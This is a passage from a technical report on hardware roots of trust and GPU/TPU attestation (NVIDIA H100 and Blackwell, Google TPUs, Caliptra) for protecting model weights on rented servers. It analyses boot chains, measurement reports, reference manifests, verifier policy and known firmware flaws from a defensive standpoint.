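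Google also releases some storage keys based on a machine's identity and firmware, much as the key service does in the serving-node example.

However, Google does not identify any TPU generation that contains Caliptra, and it wrote this description in September 2024, seven months after Caliptra 1.0. If Shah correctly reported that the first chips would reach the market in 2026, Google was partly describing hardware still in development.

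Later documents do not settle whether TPUs contain Caliptra. In its account of Private AI Compute, a service that processes users' data on TPUs, Google says it extended Titanium to TPU hardware starting with Trillium, the sixth generation. Google also says that only attested workloads run on these nodes, that administrators cannot access the workloads, and that the nodes attest to one another before exchanging user data. The use of Titanium does not establish that Trillium contains Caliptra, because Titanium also includes Titan, a separate security chip on the circuit board, and Google could have protected Trillium with Titan alone. dotmagazine describes an earlier TPU, the v5p, as "Titan-backed".

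The newer Ironwood TPU does have a root of trust inside the chip. The presentation *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) lists hardware support for secure boot, secure debugging, and Component Measurement and Authentication, a standard way for a host to request a device's identity and measurements. These features would fit Caliptra, but a proprietary root of trust could also provide them, and the presentation doesn't identify the design. Google was already deploying Ironwood at large scale in August 2025.

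Google doesn't appear to publish a list of the firmware that Ironwood measures or the reference values for it. In the process Google describes for Titanium, Google's control systems receive the reports and act as the verifier. A company that rents TPUs would therefore depend on Google both to provide the chip and to judge whether its firmware is acceptable.

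## How NVIDIA GPU servers boot and measure firmware

NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, but its H100 GPU uses a boot chain that NVIDIA designed itself. Most of the firmware in that chain is closed, but outsiders can still study it because part of the driver that starts the GPU is open source and every H100 can produce certificates and a signed report. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University used these to reconstruct how the H100 starts and attests.

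The researchers added logging to the open driver, recorded its exchanges with the GPU, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks. Their test server had eight H100s, but its software could attach only one of them to a confidential virtual machine. They couldn't observe the security processors inside the GPU directly, so they inferred parts of their account.

### The order in which the processors start

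An NVIDIA engineer described the boot order in a developer forum thread. On boards that have an external root of trust, it starts first. This separate chip, Microchip's CEC1736, controls the board's flash memory. Three processors inside the GPU follow: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and SEC2.

| Processor | What it verifies | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
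| External root of trust | The FSP's firmware | NVIDIA engineer's forum answer |
| FSP | Its own firmware, using its boot ROM, and then the GSP's first mutable code (FMC) | Forum answer and Linux kernel documentation |
| GSP | Its main firmware, which the FMC checks | Open driver code and Linux kernel documentation |
| SEC2 | Commands and data from the confidential virtual machine | Inferred from patents and recorded driver traffic |

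The external chip and the FSP's boot ROM both check the FSP's firmware, so an attacker who can write to the flash has to get past two checks. If both accept the same signing key, though, someone who steals that key could defeat both. The engineer considers the external chip more fundamental because it starts first and controls updates to the flash. On a board without it, the FSP's boot ROM is the only check at this stage.

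How SEC2 starts is less clear. According to the forum answer, it starts after the GSP, but the handover happens inside the GPU, so Gu and colleagues could not see what checks it involves. Nertney writes that NVIDIA signs all firmware on the GPU and that the GPU verifies it before running it. That should include SEC2's firmware, but the only evidence for this is NVIDIA's statement.

### How the driver delivers the GSP's firmware

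In confidential mode, the driver runs inside the customer's confidential virtual machine and supplies the GSP's firmware each time the GPU starts. Gu and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The driver unpacks two images, the FMC and the GSP's main firmware, called GSP-RM. It puts them in unprotected system memory and calculates how much GPU memory they will need.
2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the FMC's address, a hash, a public key and a signature.
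3. The FSP copies the FMC and verifies its signature. The FMC runs only if the signature is valid.
4. The FMC reads the memory sizes from step 1, reserves space in the GPU's memory, copies GSP-RM there and verifies it.
5. The FMC starts GSP-RM on the GSP.

The copying in steps 3 and 4 matters because the images start out in memory that the host can change. If the GPU checked an image there and copied it afterwards, a malicious host could swap the image in between. The GPU prevents this by checking a copy that the host can't reach. The memory sizes from step 1 are a possible weak point. Gu and colleagues mention no signature on them, so the FMC has to handle false values safely.

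The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Anyone can read the driver code for steps 1 and 2. Steps 3 to 5 happen inside the GPU. The Linux kernel documentation, which covers a newer open driver called nova-core, confirms that the FSP verifies the FMC and that the FMC verifies GSP-RM. It does not mention when the GPU makes its copies. (It also expands "FMC" as "Falcon Microcontroller", after an older family of NVIDIA control processors, but means the same firmware.)

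According to the same documentation, the message in step 2 contains a SHA-384 hash and an RSA signature with a key of about 3,000 bits. The driver also sends the public key, so the FSP must have its own trusted record of NVIDIA's key, like the key hash in Caliptra's fuses. The documentation doesn't describe this record. Unlike Caliptra 2's check, this one includes no post-quantum signature, but NVIDIA may be able to add one later because the FSP runs replaceable firmware.

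The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so a customer who rents a GPU chooses that firmware's version by choosing a driver. The data-centre operator controls the VBIOS and other firmware stored on the board. Either party could supply an outdated version that still has a valid signature.

### Blackwell and Rubin

On Ampere GPUs, SEC2 started the GSP in a longer sequence that used several pieces of firmware. NVIDIA gave this job to the FSP in the next generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. Gu and colleagues infer from NVIDIA's driver code that SEC2 can once again start the GSP from the Blackwell generation onward, through a process much like the FSP's. They think NVIDIA is probably moving its early security checks into SEC2.

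The Linux kernel documentation contradicts this, at least for nova-core. It gives one boot sequence for both Hopper and Blackwell, with "no SEC2 involvement". Hubbard's (2026) March patch, *Integrate FSP boot path into boot()*, also boots both generations through the FSP. Hubbard's June patch, *Select FSP Chain of Trust version*, uses version 1 of the exchange with the FSP for Hopper and version 2 for Blackwell.

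Both accounts could be correct if NVIDIA's own driver supports a second route that only some Blackwell products use. For now, the evidence for the FSP route is better. The route affects which part of the chip must be free of flaws. On a GPU that starts through SEC2, a bug in SEC2's boot ROM could let an attacker replace the GSP's firmware.

NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the two generations together. A root of trust in the chip checks the GPU's identity key and its firmware, and the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The white paper doesn't say which processor starts which. In May, Red Hat (2026) described NVIDIA's confidential computing as available on Hopper and Blackwell, with Rubin, the next generation, to follow.

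Blackwell changes when attestation can happen. Today, the GPU can't read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange encrypted data through a shared buffer. Blackwell's hardware supports the TDISP standard, which would let the GPU access that memory directly. A trusted component on the CPU side would first check the GPU's identity and measurements, then pass the evidence to the virtual machine, which would make the final decision. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used only the shared buffer on both generations. Linux gained early support for parts of the new method in February 2026.

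### Two keys and five certificates

NVIDIA burns a private device identity key into each H100's fuses. The GPU uses this key only to sign the certificate for a separate attestation key, which signs its reports. It derives the attestation key from a fused secret and firmware measurements, in the manner of DICE. Nertney writes that the GPU regenerates the attestation key at every full reset, without randomness. The same firmware therefore produces the same key each time.

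Gu and colleagues don't list which measurements the GPU uses to derive the key. They say the GSP's boot ROM loads the FMC just before the derivation, which suggests that the FMC is the main one. If so, a new version of GSP-RM would change the hashes in the report but not the key that signs it. Caliptra also includes its runtime firmware in the derivation, so more kinds of firmware update change the key, which helps if an attacker has stolen the old one.

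The designs also differ in how they protect the identity key. Caliptra erases its identity private key during each start-up, before any replaceable firmware runs. The H100's stays in fuses for the life of the chip. Anyone who could use it freely could certify an attestation key of their own, so the safety of the whole scheme depends on which processor can reach the identity key. NVIDIA's sources disagree about this:

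- NVIDIA's patents give SEC2 sole access to the identity key and have it produce the report.
- A 2023 conference talk by NVIDIA staff assigned attestation to the FSP.
- The forum answer has the GSP sign the report.
- The identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM, which also points to the GSP.

Gu and colleagues argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 doesn't affect security, because both are inside the trusted part of the GPU. That is true for a customer who has to trust both anyway, but if researchers found a flaw in one processor, customers would need to know whether it exposed the key. The GSP handles many commands from the driver, so it gives an attacker more opportunities than a processor that only starts the chip. According to the forum answer, the GSP runs attestation in two partitions, one that reads and writes SPDM messages and one that signs them. If the partitions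 isolate their code properly, a bug in the message handling would not expose the signing key.

The H100's chain has five certificates, which from bottom to top are the attestation, device identity, provisioner, model and root certificates. The GPU supplies the first two, and the driver supplies the other three. NVIDIA's provisioner authority signs the device identity certificate, which ties one specific GPU to NVIDIA. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA online service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked, so NVIDIA can exclude a single GPU, for example after someone extracts its key.

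### What the GPU's report contains

After checking the certificates, the verifier requests a report. The GPU returns 64 measurement records and signs them with the attestation key. Each record contains a format field, a size and a hash of one measured item, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A separate block identifies the driver and VBIOS versions, which the verifier needs to fetch the right reference values. According to the forum answer, the GPU keeps its measurements in hardware registers that firmware can extend, as in the earlier register example.

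Records of settings matter as much as records of firmware. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) note in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an earlier version of the study, that an attacker with access to the host can change the GPU's confidential-computing settings. The Linux kernel documentation describes an interface on the FSP for changing such settings, including the confidential-computing mode, without a firmware update. Each setting has an active value, which applies now, and a stored value, which applies from the next start-up. If an operator turned confidential mode off and restarted the GPU, every firmware hash would still be correct, so the verifier could detect the change only from a record of the settings.

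### Roots of trust in the rest of the server

The external chip that checks the FSP's firmware can also sign measurements of itself and of the flash contents, and it answers attestation requests that don't go through the host's operating system. A GPU with such a chip can therefore produce two reports, one from inside the GPU through the driver and one from the board, typically through the baseboard management controller (BMC). If an attacker compromised the GPU's own reporting, a bad hash from the external chip could still expose the attack. To compare the reports, a verifier needs to know that both concern the same GPU.

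NVIDIA uses the same kind of chip to protect other components. Its *Switch System Attestation View* describes the switch tray of a GB200 NVL system, a rack-scale machine in which NVSwitch chips connect the GPUs. The tray shares several kinds of component with the eight-GPU server in the serving-node example, though it is a different product.

| What signs the report | What it measures |
|---|---|
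| BMC's external root of trust | The BMC's firmware |
| FPGA's external root of trust | The configuration of the FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits |
| CPU's external root of trust | The CPU's start-up firmware (UEFI) |
| Each NVSwitch's external root of trust | The switch chip's firmware |
| TPM connected to the CPU | Operating-system bootloaders and UEFI settings |

The tray has two NVSwitch chips, so a complete check involves six signed reports. The BMC collects five over SPDM and passes them to the verifier. The sixth, from the TPM, is available only through the tray's operating system, on a different network connection. A verifier that contacts only the BMC would miss the bootloaders and the UEFI settings.

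A compromised BMC can't alter the reports it passes on, because each root of trust signs its own. It can withhold them, however, and in one case it can replay old ones. The tray's operating system offers a second way to request the SPDM reports, in which the nonce is optional and the BMC generates one if the verifier doesn't send it. An intruder on the BMC could save a good report, install malicious firmware on another component, and later return the saved report with its old nonce. The verifier can prevent this by always sending its own nonce.

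Network cards and some newer switch chips have a built-in root of trust. NVIDIA lists the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, the BlueField-3 and the NVLink 6 switch chip among the devices that support attestation over SPDM.

### What a single entry covers

Individual measurements are easiest to understand on the network cards. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Measurements* lists five entries in the first version of that card's report, and each is a single SHA-512 hash.

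| Entry | What the card hashes | Does NVIDIA publish a reference value? |
|---|---|---|
| M-0 | Security settings in the fuses and on the chip's configuration pins | No |
| M-1 | First mutable code | Yes |
| M-2 | Second boot stage | Yes |
| M-3 | Runtime firmware | Yes |
| M-4 | A list of hashes | Yes |

If someone changes one byte of the runtime firmware, M-3 changes while M-1 and M-2 stay the same, so the verifier can tell which stage changed but not how. Without a published value for M-0, the verifier can only compare it with what the same card reported before, which doesn't help if the settings were already wrong at the first check.

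Later formats cover more. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists separate entries for the card's firmware, NVIDIA's settings, the server maker's settings, the hardware configuration and the security version numbers. Another entry covers debug tokens, which turn on debugging features. It shows whether a token is in use and whether someone has applied one since the last reset. Its reference value is all zeros.

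In version 1.1.0 of the ConnectX-8 format, the debug entry was a placeholder with a constant value, and version 1.2.0 was the first to report the real status. A card with the older format could match every reference value while a debug token was active. The ConnectX-7 has the same gap, because NVIDIA has left the debug entry to future firmware. A verifier therefore has to check the format version before treating a matching report as evidence that debugging is off.

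Each external root of trust returns 64 entries. NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* lists them for the GB200 switch tray, where a verifier can compare only 28 with published values. These 28 include hashes of the root of trust's own firmware, the signing keys it accepts, and the fuses that block old firmware or revoke keys. Of the rest, 24 are reserved or unused, and 12 hold information with no reference value, such as serial numbers, version numbers and build dates.

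Entry 62 is the hash of the firmware that the protected component booted, which for the BMC's root of trust is the BMC's firmware. If an intruder installed a modified version, entry 62 would no longer match its reference value. If the intruder instead used a login flaw like the one in AMI's MegaRAC, entry 62 would still match, because the BMC would still be running its official firmware. The verifier would reject that BMC only after somebody removed the flawed version from the list of reference values.

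The table also covers a second stored copy of each firmware image, because the component could boot from that copy next time. This can cause false alarms after an update, while the root of trust copies the new version over the old one in the background. Copying can take several minutes, and a report from that interval contains two different hashes and doesn't match the reference values.

### What a GPU-only report leaves out

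A valid report from one H100 covers that GPU's firmware and settings. The rest of the server needs other evidence, and some parts matter more than others for protecting a company's weights. The table assumes that confidential mode is on.

| Missing from one GPU's report | What an attacker could do by compromising it |
|---|---|
| The confidential virtual machine | Read the weights and prompts before they reach the GPU |
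| The other seven GPUs | Read the part of the model on each compromised GPU |
| NVSwitch chips | On Hopper, read or change data moving between GPUs; on Blackwell, encryption should prevent this |
| CPU start-up firmware | Stop or disrupt the server, but not read the virtual machine's memory if the CPU's protection works |
| BMC | Cut power or install firmware, but not reach tenant data in the GPU if its locks work |
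| Network cards | Disrupt traffic, or read it if the software has not encrypted it |

The most serious omission from the GPU report is the virtual machine, which handles the decrypted weights and controls the GPU. Even a perfect GPU report gives little assurance if the software sending data to the GPU is malicious. Services now combine evidence about the virtual machine and the GPU. Intel (2026) offers a single procedure that attests a confidential virtual machine together with its H100 or B200 GPUs.

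Hopper's mode for eight GPUs encrypts data between the CPU and the GPUs but not between GPUs, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. Gu and colleagues attribute the lack of encryption between GPUs to performance. When a model is split across eight H100s, its intermediate results pass through the switches in plaintext, so a company using Hopper has good reason to require a report from each switch. Blackwell also encrypts the links between GPUs.

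If confidential mode is off, every row becomes more serious, because the host can then read the GPU's memory.

Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend that the host attest all available hardware before it creates any virtual machines. On a rented server, the host belongs to the operator, so this check protects the operator from bad components but leaves the customer dependent on the operator. To avoid that, the customer would have to collect the attestation reports directly. On the GB200 switch tray, both ways of requesting these reports require a login that the operator controls. The company's key service may therefore be able to check the GPUs and the virtual machine directly, while relying on the operator for evidence about the rest of the server.

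## From measurements to a decision to trust a node

The company's key service sends or withholds the key that decrypts the weights, based on eight GPU reports and a report on the confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA provides software that checks the GPU reports, but the company still has to decide which results are good enough.

### From a nonce to a key

In the serving-node example, the exchange could go as follows:

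1. The key service generates a 32-byte nonce and sends it to the software in the node's virtual machine.
2. That software passes the nonce to the GPU driver, which sends each GPU an SPDM request for signed measurements. Each GPU returns a report that includes the nonce. The CPU signs a separate report on the virtual machine.
3. The verifier checks each GPU's certificate chain, up to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate.
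4. The verifier asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of these certificates, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).
5. The verifier checks the signature on each report and compares the nonce.
6. The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from each report, downloads the reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements.
7. The verifier writes its findings into a result token and signs it.
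8. The key service checks the token and applies its own policy. If the node passes, the service encrypts the weight key so that only this virtual machine can decrypt it, and sends it.

For step 8, the virtual machine generates a key pair and includes a hash of the public key in the report that the CPU signs. The operator's equipment carries all the traffic, so the operator can copy the encrypted reply but can't decrypt it.

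NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* shows a request like the one in step 2, for the BlueField network processor. The request contains the nonce, the number of the slot that holds the certificate chain, and a list of the wanted measurements. A client that omits the list gets all the measurements.

Only the party that chose a nonce can use it to tell that a report is recent. NVIDIA's attestation software, in *Release/v2.3.0*, generates a nonce on the node if nobody supplies one, and the key service then cannot tell from it when the GPU signed the report. The key service should compare the nonce in the token with the one it sent, and reject replies that take more than a few minutes. Even then, this shows only when the report was signed, and most of the measurements in it were taken when the GPU started up.

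### A report with one mismatch

Suppose seven GPUs pass every check. The eighth has valid certificates, a valid signature and the right nonce, but its report contains the entries below. The values are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Reported value | Accepted values | Source of accepted values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3b7e | 3b7e | VBIOS file | Match |
| 2 | a904 | a904 or d15c | VBIOS file | Match |
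| 3 | 58f1 | 58f1 | Driver file | Match |
| 4 | c62d | 07ab | Driver file | Mismatch |
| 5 | 9e40 | None | None | Ignored |

The verifier ignores entry 5 because it has no reference value, as NVIDIA advises for its switch trays. Entry 4 makes the GPU fail verification. The whole node fails too, because this GPU would hold a slice of the weights.

The valid signature shows that nobody altered the report on its way to the verifier, so the GPU did report c62d, but it doesn't show why the GPU reported that value. The three matches don't justify leniency, because if entry 4 covers firmware that starts early, that firmware could have falsified later entries.

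### Who signs the reference values

The accepted values come from reference integrity manifests (RIMs), signed files that each list the good measurements for one firmware version. The verifier needs one RIM for the GPU's VBIOS and one for its driver package. It also checks that the two files don't both contain a value for the same entry.

NVIDIA signs the manifests for its own products. According to Gu and colleagues, each GPU manifest comes with its own certificate chain, separate from the GPU's, and the verifier completes the chain with a local copy of the root certificate. Because any edit would invalidate the signature, the verifier can use a manifest downloaded from any server or stored for years.

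For network cards and switch trays, NVIDIA uses a newer format called Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM). A CoRIM file contains a smaller record, called a CoMID, for each component, but the switch tray's two NVSwitch chips share one because they should run the same firmware. NVIDIA signs CoRIM files through a three-level chain in which a root authority certifies an authority for a group of products, which then certifies the key that signs the file. An IETF page shows NVIDIA's server returning the manifest for a ConnectX-7 card in response to a request containing the card's firmware version and part number.

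The verifier compares each GPU with the manifest for the version that the GPU reports, so an old driver package with a known flaw still matches its own manifest. NVIDIA can withdraw a version by putting the manifest's certificate on hold, a reversible form of revocation. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the status of each supported combination of versions. A company that doesn't want to wait for NVIDIA to withdraw a version needs its own list of approved versions.

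Manifests also expire. In a sample token that Intel published in June 2026, the GPU's certificates last until the year 9999, but the certificates for its manifests expire in late 2027. A healthy GPU with unchanged firmware could therefore start to fail attestation. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to install a newer version whose manifest has a valid certificate.

### What a matching hash establishes

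Premise 4 was that the verifier can tell good measurements from bad. A match shows that NVIDIA listed this firmware version, but not what the firmware does. A listed build with a backdoor or an undiscovered bug would pass verification on every GPU.

With open-source firmware, a customer could read the code, compile it and check that the hash matches the manifest, but most of the H100's firmware is closed. The security firm CENSUS tested attestation on Google Cloud machines with Intel CPUs and H100s and found that the basic exchanges worked as expected, but that customers could not independently verify the firmware those exchanges depend on.

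It can be unclear what a measurement covers. NVIDIA publishes a description of each entry for its network cards, but its GPU manifests use generic names such as "Measurement_1", and NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published an explanation of what they refer to.

A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, shows how this can mislead people. The user who started it had assumed the "driver" manifest contained hashes of NVIDIA's kernel driver, the part that runs inside the operating system. But attestation still passed after the user compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver for another purpose.

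A reply in the thread explained that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The GPU's report also covers the VBIOS and the fuses, but NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver itself. The modified driver had loaded the official firmware and the GPU had reported it correctly, so the test had not exposed a fault in the comparison.

This is a large omission for the serving node, because the kernel driver runs in the virtual machine and holds the keys that encrypt traffic to the GPU. A malicious driver could copy the weights and every prompt. The company has to check the driver through the CPU's report on the virtual machine. As the user noted, that may require Linux features such as dm-verity, which checks each block read from a disk against a known hash.

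### When attestation fails after a reboot

A verifier can also reject a GPU that may have nothing wrong with it. In early 2026, a GitHub user described an H100 in a confidential virtual machine on Google Cloud (lripoll96, 2026, *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*). Attestation passed after every full stop and start of the machine, but failed after a reboot because the measurement at index 9 did not match. Further reboots didn't help.

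Every other check passed, including the certificates, the signature, the nonce and the manifests. The failures on 19 February and 2 March had the same wrong value in entry 9, so random corruption is an unlikely cause. The second failure came a day after a fresh start that had passed.

lripoll96 asked what entry 9 measures and why a reboot changes it. The issue had no answer from NVIDIA by April, and neither a cause nor a fix appears to be public. The pattern would fit some state inside the GPU that a reboot leaves in place and a full stop clears. But modified firmware would also produce the same wrong hash each time. A full stop may also move the virtual machine to a different GPU, in which case the later pass says nothing about the one that failed.

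NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide tells users with a mismatch to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again. If the mismatch persists, they should stop using the device and report it to the machine's owner. lripoll96 couldn't reset the GPU, because Google Cloud doesn't let customers do that from inside the virtual machine. Reporting to the owner is also awkward on a rented node, where the owner is one of the parties attestation is supposed to guard against.

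Memory repairs can also cause false alarms. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA repairs faulty memory by permanently switching off the affected channels with fuses. This changes the GPU's measurements, and NVIDIA warns that attestation can then fail with drivers older than version 550.127.05. Newer drivers handle repaired GPUs correctly.

Without an explanation from NVIDIA, a full restart and a new report are safer than ignoring entry 9, even for a company with many unexplained failures. Ignoring the entry would restore service and avoid the downtime of a restart, but the verifier would then miss any attack that changed only that entry.

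### Reading the result token

NVIDIA's cloud verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, returns its findings as a signed token. Version 3 has six overall fields and 31 fields for each GPU, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. The overall part contains a hash of each GPU's results, so nobody can substitute results from another token. These fields matter most to the key service:

| Field | What it reports | Value to require |
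|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | Whether attestation as a whole succeeded | true |
| `eat_nonce` | The nonce used | The one the key service sent |
| `measres` | Whether the measurements match the manifests | success |
| `secboot` | Whether secure boot is on | true |
| `dbgstat` | Whether debug facilities are on | disabled |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` and `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | Installed versions | Versions on the company's list |
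| `x-nvidia-attestation-warning` | Whether a certificate is on hold | Empty |
| `ueid` | The GPU's identifier | Eight different values |

For the invented report, `measres` would be "fail" and the overall result would be false, even though the signature and nonce fields would be true.

The policy also needs a rule for missing values. In lripoll96's output, `secboot` and `dbgstat` were both null, which the user attributed to a known issue at NVIDIA. A policy that rejects a GPU only when `dbgstat` is "enabled" would accept a GPU whose debug status is unknown. Requiring "disabled" avoids this but rejects every GPU affected by the issue. No field directly shows whether confidential mode is on, so the company must rely on the measurements of the GPU's settings or a check by the driver.

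Companies can write their policy in the Rego language. The example in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* is meant to check that every device is a GPU with matching measurements, but it tests only whether `measres` has a value. Rego treats any text as true, including "fail". The rule also accepts an empty list of devices. A key service that relied on this rule alone could release the key to a node with mismatched GPU measurements or no GPU report. A correct rule would compare `measres` with "success" and count the GPUs.

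By default, Intel's service issues a signed token even when the evidence doesn't match the customer's policy, and lists the unmatched policies in the token. A key service that checks only the signature would accept these tokens.

### Linking the virtual machine to its GPUs

The company needs the CPU's report as well as the GPUs' reports, along with evidence that they all describe parts of the same node.

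Using the same nonce for all the reports shows only that each chip signed its report after the key service sent the nonce. The host could still have collected the reports from different machines.

A stronger link uses a field in the CPU's report that the virtual machine can fill with data of its choice. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Intel TDX and an H100 that proves facts about how a model was trained or used. The system's virtual machine obtains an attestation token from the GPU and includes it in the data that this field covers. The CPU's signature then protects the GPU's result as well, so an attacker can't replace it afterwards without invalidating the CPU's report.

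The CPU doesn't check whether the data in this field is true, so the link depends on the software that supplied it. The verifier should first check the measurement of the virtual machine, including its kernel driver. If that software is acceptable, the verifier can believe that the software collected the token from the GPU it uses.

The driver also has a cryptographic connection to the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that the two use SPDM to agree on a secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The host carries this traffic but doesn't have the keys, so an honest driver can ensure that the weights go only to the GPU that shares its keys. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with a formal verification tool, assuming that no one physically swaps a GPU. Reports relayed from a healthy GPU elsewhere are another problem for any such link.

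Intel's combined attestation service accepts reports from up to eight GPUs in one request. It checks the CPU's report itself, forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA, and puts both results in one token. Intel also offers GPU-only attestation but says this is not a complete solution.

The virtual machine's measured configuration must also prevent later access. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, which describes a setup for serving encrypted models, allows no remote login or administrator shell. Otherwise, somebody could log in after the key arrived and read the weights without changing any measured file.

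### Who runs the verifier

Whoever controls the verifier's signing key can approve any node, so the choice of verifier determines whom the company has to trust.

| Who runs the verifier | Main advantage | What the company still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | The operator can't change the verdict | NVIDIA's judgement and the availability of its service |
| Cloud operator | The company has little to set up | The operator's honesty about its own machines |
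| The company | It can inspect the evidence and set every rule | NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data |

The cloud operator is a poor choice of verifier in this example, because the company wants protection from the operator. A dishonest operator could install malicious firmware and then sign a token that marks the node as passing. An outside verifier such as Intel's avoids this conflict, but normally relies on NVIDIA for the GPU part of the check.

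In its February 2025 release, NVIDIA rates its own cloud service highest for security, above verification by the customer. That may be right for a customer who would forget to update a local verifier, but it isn't right for one who worries about pressure on NVIDIA or a compromise of its service.

A customer who runs the verifier still depends on NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes software that does the comparison on the customer's side but gets manifests and revocation data from NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of this data on the customer's premises. Trust Outpost suits networks without an internet connection but requires an agreement with NVIDIA.

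"Local" can also mean on the node itself, as in lripoll96's test. If the virtual machine runs the verifier, a malicious virtual machine can falsely report success. The company should run its verifier alongside the key service and have nodes send the original evidence.

Cloud providers' key-management services may not be able to make the decision. In *[Feature Request] Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, a user complains to NVIDIA that those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can't natively use NVIDIA's tokens as a condition for releasing a key. The company then needs a broker, such as the open-source Trustee, to read the token and fetch the key. NVIDIA tells users to run Trustee in a trusted environment. Anyone who controls the broker can obtain the key without a valid token, so it needs as much protection as the key service.

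### Policy for a large fleet

A company with one node can investigate each failure by hand, but in a fleet of a thousand, some nodes will be in the middle of an update at any time, and the policy has to handle them automatically.

Before an update, the company should add the new version to its approved list, then keep the old version there until every node has been updated. The policy accepts both versions during this period, so the company should set an end date. If the update fixes a serious flaw, the period should be short, because an attacker can keep a node on the old version for as long as the policy allows it.

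A node can also fail briefly during an update, for example because the two NVSwitch chips in a tray are running different versions. The key service can have the node retry later. It shouldn't accept a mismatch just because the operator says an update is in progress, since the operator could say the same if malicious firmware caused the mismatch.

Testing an update on a few nodes first is worthwhile because it may be impossible to reverse. According to NVIDIA's compatibility matrix, servers with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later can't return to 1.7.1 or earlier. If the new version caused failures like the one at entry 9, an operator who had already updated every node would have no working version to restore.

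Withdrawing a version is more urgent and has wider effects. By default, NVIDIA's command-line tool rejects certificates that are on hold, but it has an option to accept them. This option can keep a service running if NVIDIA suspends a firmware version that most of the fleet uses. NVIDIA may have suspended the version for a security reason, so the company running the fleet should find out why before using the option, and limit any exception to named versions and a fixed period.

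Removing a version from the list affects only new requests for the key, so nodes that already have the key continue to run. The company can require a new report from each node every few hours and stop sending users' requests to nodes whose reports fail the check. This protects future prompts, but can't take back weights that a bad node has already copied.

The verification service may also be unreachable. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token for a combined request, and it warns that the nonce may expire during a long delay. Intel recommends retrying and using an NVIDIA access key. NVIDIA doesn't guarantee availability without a key, and NVIDIA's (2025) terms for its free research service exclude any service-level agreement.

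During an outage, a key service can fail closed by withholding the key or fail open by releasing it without a verdict. Failing open is dangerous here because the operator controls the node's network. If the node contacts the verifier, the operator can block the connection and get the key without passing attestation. A released key also cannot be taken back, whereas a delayed start does no permanent damage.

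Failing closed during an outage often delays only a few nodes. Suppose each of 1,000 nodes restarts once every 50 days on average. About 20 restart each day, so an hour-long outage would delay roughly one node, and the others would continue to serve users with the keys they already have. But if a power cut or an urgent patch restarts the whole fleet during an outage, the policy would delay every node. Staggering planned restarts reduces this risk for patches but not for power cuts.

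Local copies of NVIDIA's data help with both. Manifests are easy to store because the accepted values for a given version rarely change. Revocation data goes out of date faster. A sample OCSP response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours, so a stored copy could still list a certificate as good almost a day after NVIDIA revoked it. The verifier can require a fresh response by including a nonce in its request, but then it can't use stored responses during an outage.

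Whoever runs the store can also return an older answer that hasn't yet expired. NVIDIA's template makes the platform operator and the security team responsible for the store. On a rented node, the company should keep its own copy and decide in advance the maximum age of an answer it will accept when releasing keys.

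## Faults in the root of trust and the case for open designs

No measurement covers the boot ROM, so a verifier must assume that the root of trust behaves as specified (premise 2). Testing that assumption means examining the design or attacking the chip. Caliptra's design is public, and since 2023 auditors, academics and AI agents have found faults in it.

### Why a ROM fault is permanent

When someone finds a bug in Caliptra's runtime firmware, the vendor can release a fix, and the new hash and alias key let the key service tell which nodes are running it. This doesn't work for the boot ROM because it is part of the chip's circuitry. A bug there affects every chip made from the same design, and the vendor can correct only chips it has not yet manufactured. MacDonald and colleagues cite unpatchable boot ROM flaws in Apple devices and the Nintendo Switch as precedents. Other fixed circuits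 have the same problem. In the conference talk *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*, Saarinen (2025) pointed out that nobody can patch Adams Bridge, Caliptra's circuit for post-quantum signatures, because it has no programmable parts. Firmware can sometimes work around such a fault but cannot remove it.

A recent ROM bug could let altered firmware pass attestation. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers Caliptra's ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 in subsystem mode. During a firmware update without a full restart, the ROM did not confirm that the new image was in the memory area reserved for it, so an attacker could alter the image after the ROM had checked it and before the ROM loaded it. Attestation would still report the original image's hash. Caliptra derives the runtime alias key from that hash, so the altered firmware would presumably also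 get the official firmware's key, and a verifier would see the expected hash with a valid signature.

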